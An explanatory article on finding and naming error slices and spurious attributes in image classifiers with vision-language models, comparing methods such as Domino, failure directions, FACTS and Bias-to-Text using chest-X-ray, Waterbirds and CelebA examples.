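# Naming error slices and spurious attributes with vision-language models

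## What an error slice is and what it means to name one

An image classifier can score well on average and still fail repeatedly on a group of images that share a feature, such as an unusual background, a rare variety of the object or a piece of equipment in the frame. Researchers call such a group an error slice. Several methods now use models that connect images with language to find error slices and describe them in words, so that a person can check the description and repair the classifier. The description is more useful if the attribute it names causes the failures than if the attribute only tends to be present when they occur.

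The best-known example comes from chest X-rays. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance.) A radiologist reviewed the errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. When drain labels were added to the test set, the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected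 performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The classifier performed much worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

Newer models still have this problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text, and five did better on images with drains. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pretrained models on small pneumothoraces only, with a simple classifier on top of each. The best model found 96.7% of the cases with a chest tube, but all eight were no better than guessing on cases without one.

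The size of the gap varies. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) measured 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for MedCLIP, one of the six models in the earlier comparison. Their drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from another classifier, and three of the five images they inspected by eye showed a drain despite being labelled as having none. Their group with drains also included 10,494 images without pneumothorax and 1,692 with it, and within that group the presence of a drain cannot help distinguish the two.

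### Slices, error slices and spurious attributes

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share an attribute, for instance photographs taken at night. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives subgroup, subpopulation and stratum as synonyms. An error slice is a slice on which the model does clearly worse than on comparable data. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state the condition formally. Let h be the audited model, meaning the one whose failures the auditor is looking for. Let X be an image, Y its true label, and S a variable that equals 1 inside the slice and 0 outside. Let ℓ be a score that is higher for better predictions, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model underperforms on the slice if

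E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

where E stands for the expected value and ε is a margin that depends on the application. With a margin of ten percentage points, a model that gets 90% right outside the slice and 72% inside meets the condition. One that gets 84% inside does not.

The size of the gap depends on the comparison. The AUC for cases without drains is 0.10 below the overall AUC of 0.87 and 0.17 below the AUC for cases with drains. A gap can also come from case mix, where one group contains harder diseases or a different share of positive labels. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) guards against this by sampling the same combinations of findings and labels for every demographic group.

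Many X-ray collections don't record drains, so the slice can't be found by filtering a spreadsheet. Slice discovery is the search for error slices in data that has no labels for them. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a trained model and a dataset with class labels and returns candidate groups. The model should do badly on each group, and the members should share something a person would recognise. Stanford AI Lab considers the second requirement harder to meet.

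A spurious attribute is correlated with a class in the training data but does not make an image belong to that class. The drain is spurious for pneumothorax because it is part of the treatment, not the disease. The attribute is named "chest drain", while the error slice consists of pneumothorax cases *without* a drain and patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, for whom relying on the drain produces false alarms.

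### Linking images to words

Many methods use CLIP to link pictures and language. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors have the same length, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence. In training, the encoders receive N images and their N texts at a time, which form N² possible pairs. Training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N.

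Similarity here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For example, suppose an image is at (0.6, 0.8), the text "a duck in a forest" is at (0.8, 0.6) and the text "a parked car" is at (0.8, −0.6). The duck text scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the car text scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The score reflects how well a text and an image go together and doesn't depend on the audited model.

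A captioner is a model that writes a description of an image, word by word. Radford and colleagues first tried to train CLIP this way but gave it up as inefficient, because predicting the exact words is much harder than matching texts to images. As a result, CLIP can only rank candidate names that somebody supplies, while a captioner can mention things the auditor would never have listed, and sometimes things that are not in the picture.

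### Waterbirds, CelebA and two ways of keeping score

Researchers try most methods on two datasets whose spurious attribute they know in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, whereas the test set divides each class evenly between the two backgrounds. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. There the task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, since few of the blond people in the collection are men. The group counts in *SAGE* (2026) show how lopsided the training sets are:

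| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Non-blond woman | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Non-blond man | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Blond man | 1,387 |

Each combination of class and attribute forms a group, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Suppose a classifier gets 99% of landbirds on land right, 80% of landbirds on water, 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy, weighted by the number of training examples in each group, is 96.9%, but its worst-group accuracy is 60%. Waterbirds on land are so rare that getting all of them wrong instead of all of them right would lower the average by only 1.2 points. These invented figures are close to real ones. With ordinary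 training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA.

Some Waterbirds labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a corrected version. *SpurLens* (2025) adds that general-purpose multimodal models, which never trained on the skewed backgrounds, may make mistakes because the images look artificial, not because of the background.

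Worst-group accuracy is used to evaluate classifiers. A common measure for slice discovery methods is precision-at-10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the true slice. If the true slice is waterbirds on land and seven of the top ten images show waterbirds on land, the score is 0.7. Only the top ten images affect the score, so a slice with ten correct images followed by four hundred stray ones still scores 1.0, even if its name is wrong.

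### Three things a correct name can mean

Suppose a method returns a group of pneumothorax cases that the classifier missed, along with a phrase to describe them. To be correct, the phrase must at least fit the images in the group. "Frontal chest X-ray" fits them, but it also fits every other image in CXR14. The classifier's accuracy on images that match the phrase is therefore the same as its overall accuracy, so the phrase doesn't help predict where the classifier will fail.

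A more useful name describes images on which the model does worse even outside the group that the method returned. The patient's sex can meet this standard, because several studies found that chest X-ray classifiers do better on one sex than on the other. An auditor who named a slice after the lower-scoring sex would be describing a repeatable gap.

The name could still be wrong about the cause. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, trained pneumothorax classifiers on CheXpert, another public X-ray collection, and found a significant difference in AUC between men and women. Among patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a drain. When the test set had equal shares of drains in both sexes, the difference in AUC was no longer significant, so it was largely due to the drains.

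In the strongest sense, then, a name is correct if the attribute itself makes the model fail, so that changing only that attribute in an image changes the prediction. The evidence that drains meet this standard is good but incomplete. Olesen and colleagues found that the classifier's confidence in pneumothorax was higher when the image showed a drain. This held for both sexes, in two datasets, and whether or not the patient had the disease. Because Li and colleagues included only small pneumothoraces, the drained cases are unlikely to have been easier just because more air had escaped. Patients with drains may differ in other ways, though. Olesen and colleagues' best and worst slices also differed in the patients' other diseases, which they did not investigate. None of these studies ran a classifier on the same X-ray with and without its drain.

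Names from language models are most open to doubt where the second sense differs from the third. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that such names come from a separate model with no access to how the audited model reached its decision, so they may miss the real source of the error.

### Slices that fail for other reasons

Some error slices don't involve a spurious attribute. Eyuboglu and colleagues sort slices by the reason for the failure. The drain example is a *correlation slice*, which consists of images that show either the class or the attribute that usually accompanies it, but not both. Melanoma without ink is another. Dermatologists mark suspicious spots with a violet pen, and classifiers that learn to rely on the marks do worse on unmarked lesions.

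A *rare slice* contains a variety that seldom occurs in the training data. It contributes so little to the training loss that a model can perform poorly on it and still have a low overall loss. In a hip-fracture dataset that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues analysed, the classifier found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical ones, which made up 13% of the cases. Models don't always perform poorly on rare slices, however. In their analysis of bone and joint X-rays, images with metal hardware were only 11% of the abnormal cases but had the highest AUC, 0.98, presumably because metal is easy to see.

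In a *noisy-label slice*, the labels are wrong more often than elsewhere. Degenerative joint disease was common in the same bone and joint data, but only 60% of those cases were labeled abnormal. The AUC on these cases was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. The signs of the disease are also subtle, which may have contributed to the lower AUC. Where the test labels have the same fault, some of the apparent errors are correct predictions.

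"Cervical fracture" and "degenerative disease" are correct names in the first two senses, but neither identifies a spurious attribute that the auditor could remove. A rare slice needs more examples, and a noisy one needs better labels.

### The order of work

An audit starts by finding groups of images on which the model does badly, then names what the images in each group share. Domino, for example, clusters images by their CLIP-style vectors and the model's mistakes, then picks the phrase closest to each cluster. The auditor next checks the name on images not used in the search, to see whether accuracy drops wherever the description applies. Testing whether the attribute causes the errors makes sense only after this check, and it means varying the attribute while keeping everything else as close to constant as possible.

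*Repair* comes last because it depends on that test. An auditor who stopped at the patient's sex would probably rebalance the training data between men and women. Olesen and colleagues report that earlier researchers had tried this on chest X-rays and the gap remained.

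## Clustering errors in a shared image-text space and labelling the clusters

Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, finds groups of errors and names them. It needs labelled images that the audited model did not train on, the model's predictions for those images, and a list of phrases. It doesn't need access to the model's internal workings, so an auditor can use it on a model available only through a query interface. Its three steps are embed, slice and describe.

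### Embedding and slicing

In the embed step, an encoder such as CLIP turns every image into a vector. The slice step must then group the vectors so that each group contains similar images and similar mistakes. Ordinary clustering uses only similarity, so it might group birds by species whether or not the classifier got them right. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that appending each image's loss to its vector as one more number often failed to fix this, probably because one number has little influence among hundreds.

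Domino instead fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups, each with its own typical vector, label and prediction. Fitting means choosing the groups that maximise

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ = 1) · P(Z = zᵢ | Sⱼ = 1) · P(Y = yᵢ | Sⱼ = 1)^γ · P(Ŷ = h(xᵢ) | Sⱼ = 1)^γ

Here i indexes the images and j the candidate slices. P(Sⱼ = 1) is the share of all images that belong to slice j. The second factor is high when the image's vector zᵢ lies near the centre of the slice, which Domino models as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. The third is the frequency of the image's true label yᵢ within the slice, and the fourth is the frequency of the audited model's prediction h(xᵢ) there. Because labels and predictions have separate factors, a slice can mainly contain one kind of error, such as cars that the model failed to recognise.

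The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. Suppose slices A and B are equally large and contain the same mix of true labels. An image's vector is 100 times as probable under A as under B, but the model's prediction for it has a probability of 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. With γ = 0, only appearance matters. With γ = 1, the odds favour A by 100 × 0.25 = 25 to 1. With γ = 10, 0.25 becomes 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million, and the odds favour B by roughly 10,000 to 1. A high γ therefore gives slices with more uniform errors, but the images in a slice may have little in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10. They advise lowering it when slices look incoherent and raising it when the model does well on them.

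The fitted slices include many on which the model does well. In the paper's experiments, Domino fitted 25 slices and kept those whose predicted class proportions differed most from the true ones. If 90% of a slice's images are cars and the model predicts "car" for only 20% of the slice, the difference is 0.7 for "car" and 0.7 for "not car", or 1.4 in total. This measure misses errors that cancel out. If half the images are cars and the model gets every image wrong, half its predictions are still "car" and the difference is zero. Domino makes slices with such opposing errors less likely by starting each slice from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts images by true label and predicted label.

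### Choosing the phrase

In the describe step, Domino averages the vectors in a slice and subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class. It then takes the dot product of the result with the vector of each phrase on the list. The phrase with the highest dot product becomes the slice's name.

A two-dimensional example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose the word "bird" has the vector (1, 0) and "water" has (0, 1). A slice of birds on water has the average (0.8, 0.6), and the class of all birds has the average (0.8, 0.1). Without the subtraction, "bird" scores 0.8 and "water" 0.6, so the slice is labelled "bird", which is accurate but useless as a name. Subtracting the class average leaves (0, 0.5), so "water" now scores higher, with 0.5 against 0 for "bird".

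The same arithmetic shows that the rule works poorly for missing attributes. A slice of birds away from water might have the average (0.8, 0). Subtracting the class average leaves (0, −0.1), so "water" now scores lowest. Similarly, for a slice of collapsed lungs without a chest drain, "chest drain" would tend to rank near the bottom. An auditor who reads only the top phrases would not notice that the drain is missing, unless the list happened to contain a phrase such as "no chest drain".

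In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues ran Domino on a widely used ImageNet classifier that they were testing as a car detector. The classifier made 155 mistakes on 50,000 images. Domino's slices included car interiors, cars driving off-road, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, as well as one slice whose images seemed to have nothing in common. Several of the 155 mistakes were cars that the dataset had labelled as something else. In another test, they planted a correlation between neckties and eyeglasses in CelebA and trained a necktie detector. The detector correctly rejected 99.1% of people without a necktie overall, but only about half of those who wore glasses. Domino returned a slice of 69 images, almost all of them people with glasses and no tie, and its phrases described them correctly.

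Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often this works on planted slices in everyday photographs, which formed part of a larger benchmark with 1,235 settings. They counted a name as correct if it was the planted attribute or a synonym. The 2022 results were:

| Kind of slice | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
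| Noisy-label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The list held thousands of phrases, so these rates are far above chance, but they are low for an auditor who intends to act on the first phrase. Domino always returns a phrase, and the score only ranks the phrases against each other, so a wrong name is hard to tell from a right one.

The correlation row is the most relevant to spurious attributes. The researchers created each correlation themselves and kept only classifiers whose accuracy was at least ten points lower on the resulting slice, so a correct name in that row probably identifies something the classifier relied on. The figure does not apply to an ordinary dataset, where several attributes may accompany the errors and none was deliberately made the cause.

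### When the confusion matrix is enough

The mixture model's average precision-at-10 on rare and noisy-label slices in everyday photographs was 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method. On correlation slices, it did worse than a baseline that only sorts images into the cells of the confusion matrix. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong.

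The result is understandable. If a classifier uses glasses to detect neckties, most of its false positives will be people wearing glasses. Those false positives already form the error slice, so clustering them adds little.

However, the cell's purity depends on the mix of images. If a classifier recognises 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land, then in a test set with equal numbers of both, 89% of the missed waterbirds are on land. In the Waterbirds training mix, with 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, the same error rates would give about 53 misses on water and 22 on land, so only 30% of the missed waterbirds would be on land. An auditor whose images are as skewed as the training data can't assume that a cell contains one kind of failure.

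For spurious attributes, finding the group is often easier than naming it, and most of the risk of error is in the name. Konforti and colleagues' objection to names from a separate model applies here, since Domino's names come from CLIP and the phrase list. Domino compares the slice with its class and reports the most conspicuous difference in content. If people with glasses and no tie also tend to be older, "elderly" is a candidate name too, whether or not age affects the prediction.

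CLIP's text side is needed to name a group of errors, but much less to find it. BiT, an image-only encoder, found slices in trained image classifiers as well as CLIP did. Stanford AI Lab reports a lead of at least 9 points for image-text encoders, but on photographs that lead came from tests with simulated predictions and did not appear with trained classifiers. Using CLIP instead of the trained classifier's own internal features raised precision-at-10 by nearly 15 points. The gain was much smaller on correlation slices, because a classifier that relies on glasses, for example, must already represent glasses somewhere in its features.

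### Failure directions

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) train a linear support vector machine (SVM) for each class instead of clustering errors. The SVM, a simple classifier that separates two sets of points with a flat boundary, learns to predict from an image's CLIP vector x whether the audited model will classify the image correctly. Its output is w · x + b, where b is a constant and w, which gives the failure direction, is a vector perpendicular to the boundary. Low values mark images that resemble the model's mistakes, and high values mark easy images.

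They name the direction using a reference caption r that fits the whole class, such as "a photo of a person", and more specific captions c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". For each c, they compute (c − r) / ‖c − r‖, which isolates what the extra words add and scales it to length 1, and score the result with the SVM. The lowest-scoring caption describes the hard images, and the highest-scoring one describes the easy images. The easy caption can help name an attribute that the hard images lack. For example, if a classifier fails on patients without a drain, "chest drain" should appear as the easy caption.

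In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones. The training set had four old men for every old woman, and four young women for every young man. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those that the SVMs flagged as likely errors. The top caption for the hard images in the "old" class was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face", followed by captions with heavy makeup and brown hair. The researchers planted only the "woman" attribute. The other words describe features that tend to go with it, and the caption ranking does not separate the two.

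Jain and colleagues also ran Domino on this classifier, and its top captions included "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of a hungry man". They attribute these odd captions to Domino's choosing the phrase closest to the average of a slice. That may be part of the reason, but the two methods also chose from different lists of phrases. Jain and colleagues built theirs by combining a few adjectives and nouns with CelebA's own attributes, so it contained no film stars' names.

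Their most quoted naming result needs similar care. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, each of 20 broad classes contains five narrower ones, such as beavers and dolphins among aquatic mammals. They removed 75% of the training images of one narrow class from each broad class. The method ranked the depleted class first in 80% of cases and in the top two in 95%. It ranked only the five narrower classes within each broad class, so random guessing would have given 20% and 40%. This is a much easier test than picking one phrase from thousands, so the 80% is not comparable to Domino's 35–41%.

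The SVM's accuracy at predicting errors on images it hasn't seen also measures how consistent the errors are. If the accuracy is low, the class probably has no simple error pattern to name. The accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation that the researchers planted.

Predicting errors well does not establish their cause. Among chest X-rays of patients without effusion (fluid around the lungs), 38% were taken from front to back, a view hospitals use when a patient is too ill to stand. These images made up 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the images the SVM flagged. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model might use the view to judge whether a patient is healthy. But such images are also usually less clear, and the patients are sicker, so the view could accompany the errors without causing them.

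### Amplifying the correlation first

An SVM gives one direction per class, so it can't separate several failures within a class. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) designed *FACTS* ("First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice") for this case.

They begin by training a new model on the same data with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that restricts the model to simple rules. If the background is easier to learn than the object, the restricted model relies on the background. It is then confidently right on typical images, such as aeroplanes in the sky, and confidently wrong on exceptions, such as aeroplanes on the ground. They try several penalty strengths and keep the one that spreads the model's confidence in the correct label most widely within each class, which requires no background labels.

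The second stage is a mixture model like Domino's, but FACTS fits a separate mixture for each class and replaces the predicted label with the restricted model's full set of output scores, which also show how confident the model was. The mixture combines these scores with CLIP vectors, so that images in a slice should look alike and be misclassified in the same way.

Yenamandra and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. They arranged NICO++ so that each of six classes mostly appeared in one of six contexts, for instance birds on grass. Each class then had five slices in which the usual pairing did not hold. The rows for NICO++ differ in how often the pairing held in training. The figures are precision-at-10:

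| Dataset | Failure directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 75% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++, 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++, 95% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The methods perform similarly on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have at most one such slice per class, but differ greatly when there are five per class. The gain depends on the amplification. When the researchers replaced the restricted model's scores with those of an ordinarily trained model, precision on the last dataset fell from 0.62 to 0.36. The slices are still far from complete. When the researchers took as many images from the best-matching slice as the true slice contains, they recovered 34% of the true slice on average, compared with 15% for Domino.

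FACTS finds slices where a correlation in the data breaks down, using a model made to rely on that correlation. The audited model may have learned to ignore the correlation, so it may not fail on these slices. Yenamandra and colleagues show images from such slices that an ordinarily trained model classified correctly using the object, while the model made to rely on the correlation used the background and failed. An auditor should therefore measure the audited model's own accuracy on a slice before calling it an error slice.

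Each slice takes its name from the most frequent keyword in automatically generated captions. Among the bird slices, two were labelled "water" and "sunset". Sunset is not one of the dataset's six contexts, so that slice presumably corresponds to the one annotated as "dim lighting". "Sunset" fits the images, but it would lead an auditor to look for orange skies when the problem might be dark photographs in general.

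### Earlier methods that leave the naming to people

GEORGE and Spotlight, which predate Domino, produce groups without descriptions. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced GEORGE in *No Subclass Left Behind*. It clusters each class separately in the audited model's own feature space, then trains a new model to do well on its worst cluster. The clusters contain most of a failing group but also many other images. The best cluster for waterbirds on land contained 91% of that group, but only 19% of the cluster's images were waterbirds on land.

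Whether a cluster this impure can still be named depends on the stray images. Suppose waterbirds on land have the average vector a and other waterbirds the average b. The class average is 0.05a + 0.95b, since 5% of waterbirds are on land. If the stray images are typical of the class, the cluster average is 0.19a + 0.81b. Subtracting the class average, as Domino does, would leave 0.14(a − b), which points in the same direction as a − b and therefore selects the same phrase. If the stray images share another feature, such as a dark picture, that feature remains in the difference and may determine the name.

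In photographs of skin lesions, GEORGE found a group of benign images that its designers had not labelled. Nearly half of the benign images contained a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also split the benign images without a patch and isolated a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.875 when the benign images were limited to these harder cases. Sohoni and colleagues could identify the cluster because the dataset recorded which lesions had been biopsied. Matching phrases to the pixels might never have produced the label "needed a biopsy", because it describes the patient's treatment.

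*The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) searches the model's feature space for one region where the loss is high. An image at distance d from the region's centre receives the weight max(1 − τd², 0), where τ controls how narrow the region is. The algorithm adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss while keeping the sum of the weights at or above a minimum. Without this minimum, the region would shrink to the few worst images. The algorithm then reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

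For a classifier that predicted gender from faces, the first three regions contained side views, young children, and shadowed or obscured faces, which people could recognise at a glance. On chest X-rays, d'Eon and colleagues noticed images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but could not tell what the others had in common because none of them was a radiologist. They also warn that a model trained on a spurious correlation may behave differently. For example, a classifier that has learned only backgrounds from Waterbirds mostly represents backgrounds, so a region of its feature space may not separate the types of bird at all.

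### Phrase lists, unfamiliar images and the number of slices

With automatic naming, nobody has to spot the pattern, but the right name must be on the list of candidate phrases. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues made this list by putting each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia into "a photo of …". The list covers many objects but hardly any combinations, such as "car seen from inside". For CelebA, they had a language model fill the gaps in about thirty templates and kept the 10,000 most natural phrases. A longer list is more likely to include the right phrase, but it also adds competing phrases, including names of celebrities. A short list of known attributes gives tidier results but can only confirm what somebody already suspected.

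Both the list and the encoder are harder to obtain for medical images. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained other encoders on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. With simulated predictions, the better of these found the groups with a precision-at-10 of 0.765, not far ahead of the 0.695 for BiT, a general image encoder. For names, they used a list of 159,830 physicians' reports. Each report mentions many things about one patient, so somebody has to decide which part describes the slice. The paper shows examples in which relevant fragments appear but gives no success rate for names on X-rays, so the 35–41% applies only to everyday photographs. The X-ray experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that a general CLIP model can pick up coarse differences such as blur and brightness, but it does not show that CLIP can name a drain.

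The right number of slices is also unknown in advance. Too few slices group different failures together, so the average vector describes none of them well, while too many split one failure across several small slices. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering often missed small groups, which frequently have the worst performance, while using too many clusters produced spurious ones that made the model look worse than it was. They choose the number automatically with the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, then split the clusters further and discard splits that seem unjustified. Spotlight has the same problem with its minimum region size. Regions were too selective to show a pattern at 0.1% of the data and too broad at 10%, so d'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% for images.

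Domino's settings vary between demonstrations. The paper fits 25 slices with γ = 10, whereas the walkthrough by Eyuboglu and colleagues fits 60 with a weight of 40 for cars and 30 with a weight of 20 for neckties. FACTS fits 36 per class, which makes 216 slices on NICO++ for 30 true ones. Precision-at-10 counts only the best match for each true slice, so the benchmark doesn't penalize surplus slices, but an auditor has to check the name of each one. Sorting the slices by accuracy reduces this work, and in tests by Yenamandra and colleagues it put most of the relevant ones near the top.

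## Mining keywords from captions of misclassified images

Domino can only return phrases from a list supplied in advance. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) presents Bias-to-Text (B2T), which needs no such list. A captioner describes the misclassified images, and words that recur in the captions become candidate names.

The auditor collects the images of one class that the audited model misclassifies and captions each one. B2T's default captioner, ClipCap, turns CLIP's image vector into a sentence. YAKE, a keyword extractor, then ranks the words and short phrases in the captions by features of the text, such as how often and where they occur. B2T keeps up to 20 candidates of at most three words each.

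As with Domino, words such as "bird" that fit the whole class are useless as names. B2T therefore gives each keyword a the score

s(a) = (1/|W|) Σ_{x in W} cos(a, x) − (1/|C|) Σ_{x in C} cos(a, x)

Here W is the set of misclassified images of the class, C is the set of correctly classified ones, and cos(a, x) is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the word and the image. Suppose a hair classifier misclassifies three images of blond people and correctly classifies three others. The similarities between "man" and the misclassified images are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.20, which average 0.23. For the correctly classified images, they are 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20, which average 0.21. The score for "man" is the difference, 0.02. If "hair" averages 0.24 in both sets, it scores 0.

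The published scores go up to 7.01. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so the scores are evidently multiplied by 100. "Man" would score 2 on that scale. Kim and colleagues use keywords that score above 1.0.

### What B2T found

The accuracies below appear to cover the images whose captions contain the keyword.

| Class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy with keyword | Accuracy for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
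| Blond (CelebA) | man | 1.22 | 38.2% | 86.0% |
| Waterbird (Waterbirds) | forest | 2.12 | 61.5% | about 75% |
| Ant (ImageNet) | flower | 1.03 | 20.9% | 30.0% |
| Wardrobe (Dollar Street) | cave | 1.83 | 0.0% | 60.7% |

The first two rows recover attributes researchers already knew about. Another list for waterbirds includes "bamboo", with a score of 2.85. The keyword is correct and more specific than the dataset's label, "land".

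Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from countries with different income levels. For the keyword "cave", Kim and colleagues show a wardrobe in Tanzania that the classifier mistook for a poncho. The caption is "the cave is full of surprises", although there is no cave in the picture. They interpret the word as a sign that wardrobes in poorer households often stand in dark rooms. That is plausible, but it means the researchers came up with the name "dark room" themselves, using B2T's keyword only as a hint. The evidence is also thin, because other wardrobe keywords have accuracies such as 33.3% and 50.0%, which suggests groups of just a few images.

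When the classifier misclassified ants, it usually predicted "bee", and the keywords included both "flower" and "bee". The keyword "bee" could mean that some images are mislabelled, that some show both insects, or that the captioner made the same mistake as the classifier. A shared mistake is plausible because the audited model was a version of CLIP, ClipCap builds on CLIP, and CLIP also computed the scores. Flowers cannot fully explain the errors, because the classifier recognised only 30% of all ants and so presumably also fails on most ants without a flower.

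### Reading a keyword

Kim and colleagues point out in a footnote that a B2T keyword is the opposite of what the model relies on. The keyword "man" describes the blond people whom the classifier misses, because it relies on some feature of women to recognise blond hair. Likewise, the keyword "forest" for misclassified waterbirds suggests that the classifier relies on water to recognise them.

The rule is less clear when there are many classes. "Flower" describes the ants that the classifier misses, but the classifier probably relies on the flower itself as evidence for a bee. An auditor should therefore also check the predicted class. If the classifier mostly mistakes the images for one class that often appears with the attribute, the keyword may name the cue directly.

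Like Domino, B2T has difficulty with missing attributes, because captions rarely mention what is absent. The useful word, such as "drain", would appear in the captions of correctly classified images, which B2T does not search for keywords.

### The correlation of −0.95

As evidence that the score measures bias, Kim and colleagues report that it has a correlation of −0.95 with "subgroup accuracy" across the waterbird keywords. Their "subgroup accuracy" is an AUC, not accuracy in the usual sense, and they compute it for each keyword by ranking the waterbirds by CLIP similarity to the word. In effect, it is the probability that a random correctly classified waterbird is closer to the word than a random misclassified one. The AUC is 0.29 for "bamboo" and about 0.5 for "bird".

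The keyword score uses the same similarities for the same two sets of images. It subtracts one average from the other, while the AUC counts how often an image from one set ranks above an image from the other. If the similarities in both sets follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, then

AUC = Φ(−s / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 3.6 on the published scale, a score of 0 gives an AUC of 0.50, a score of 1 gives 0.42 and a score of 2.85 gives 0.29. The same would be true of a word that describes nothing in the pictures. Much of the correlation is therefore built in, and it can't show that birds in bamboo forests are harder to classify.

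Comparing the scores with accuracies based on captions is rougher but less circular. For waterbirds, the correlation across the 20 keywords listed with such accuracies is only −0.06, or −0.40 without "area" and "great bird", whose accuracy of zero probably reflects one or two images each. For landbirds, it is −0.57. These figures are noisy because the groups are small, and the waterbird list differs slightly from the one behind the −0.95. They suggest that higher scores tend to go with lower accuracy, but much less reliably than −0.95 implies.

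The ranking can miss keywords that mark low-accuracy groups. Accuracy is 27.8% on images of blond people whose captions contain "player", lower than for "man", but "player" scores only 0.42. Among landbirds, "ocean" and "species in flight" both have an accuracy of 44.4%, but "ocean" scores 3.41 and "species in flight" scores −0.92, so an auditor who reads only the top of the list would not see the keyword about flight.

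For an independent check, people or a model unrelated to CLIP would need to mark which images show the attribute, without knowing which ones the classifier got right. The images should be new, because every B2T keyword comes from the caption of at least one misclassified image, which makes rare words look harmful whatever they mean. The auditor could then compare accuracy with and without the attribute within the class, and repeat the comparison for randomly chosen words. Successful retraining can't replace this check, because when Kim and colleagues added the meaningless keyword "face" to "man", the retrained classifier's worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.0%.

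### What captioners omit and what they add

B2T can't find an attribute that never appears in the captions. ClipCap was trained on captions in which general terms replace specific names, and its captions often use "biological species" for a bird. If a classifier failed only on cormorants, these captions would hardly reveal the pattern.

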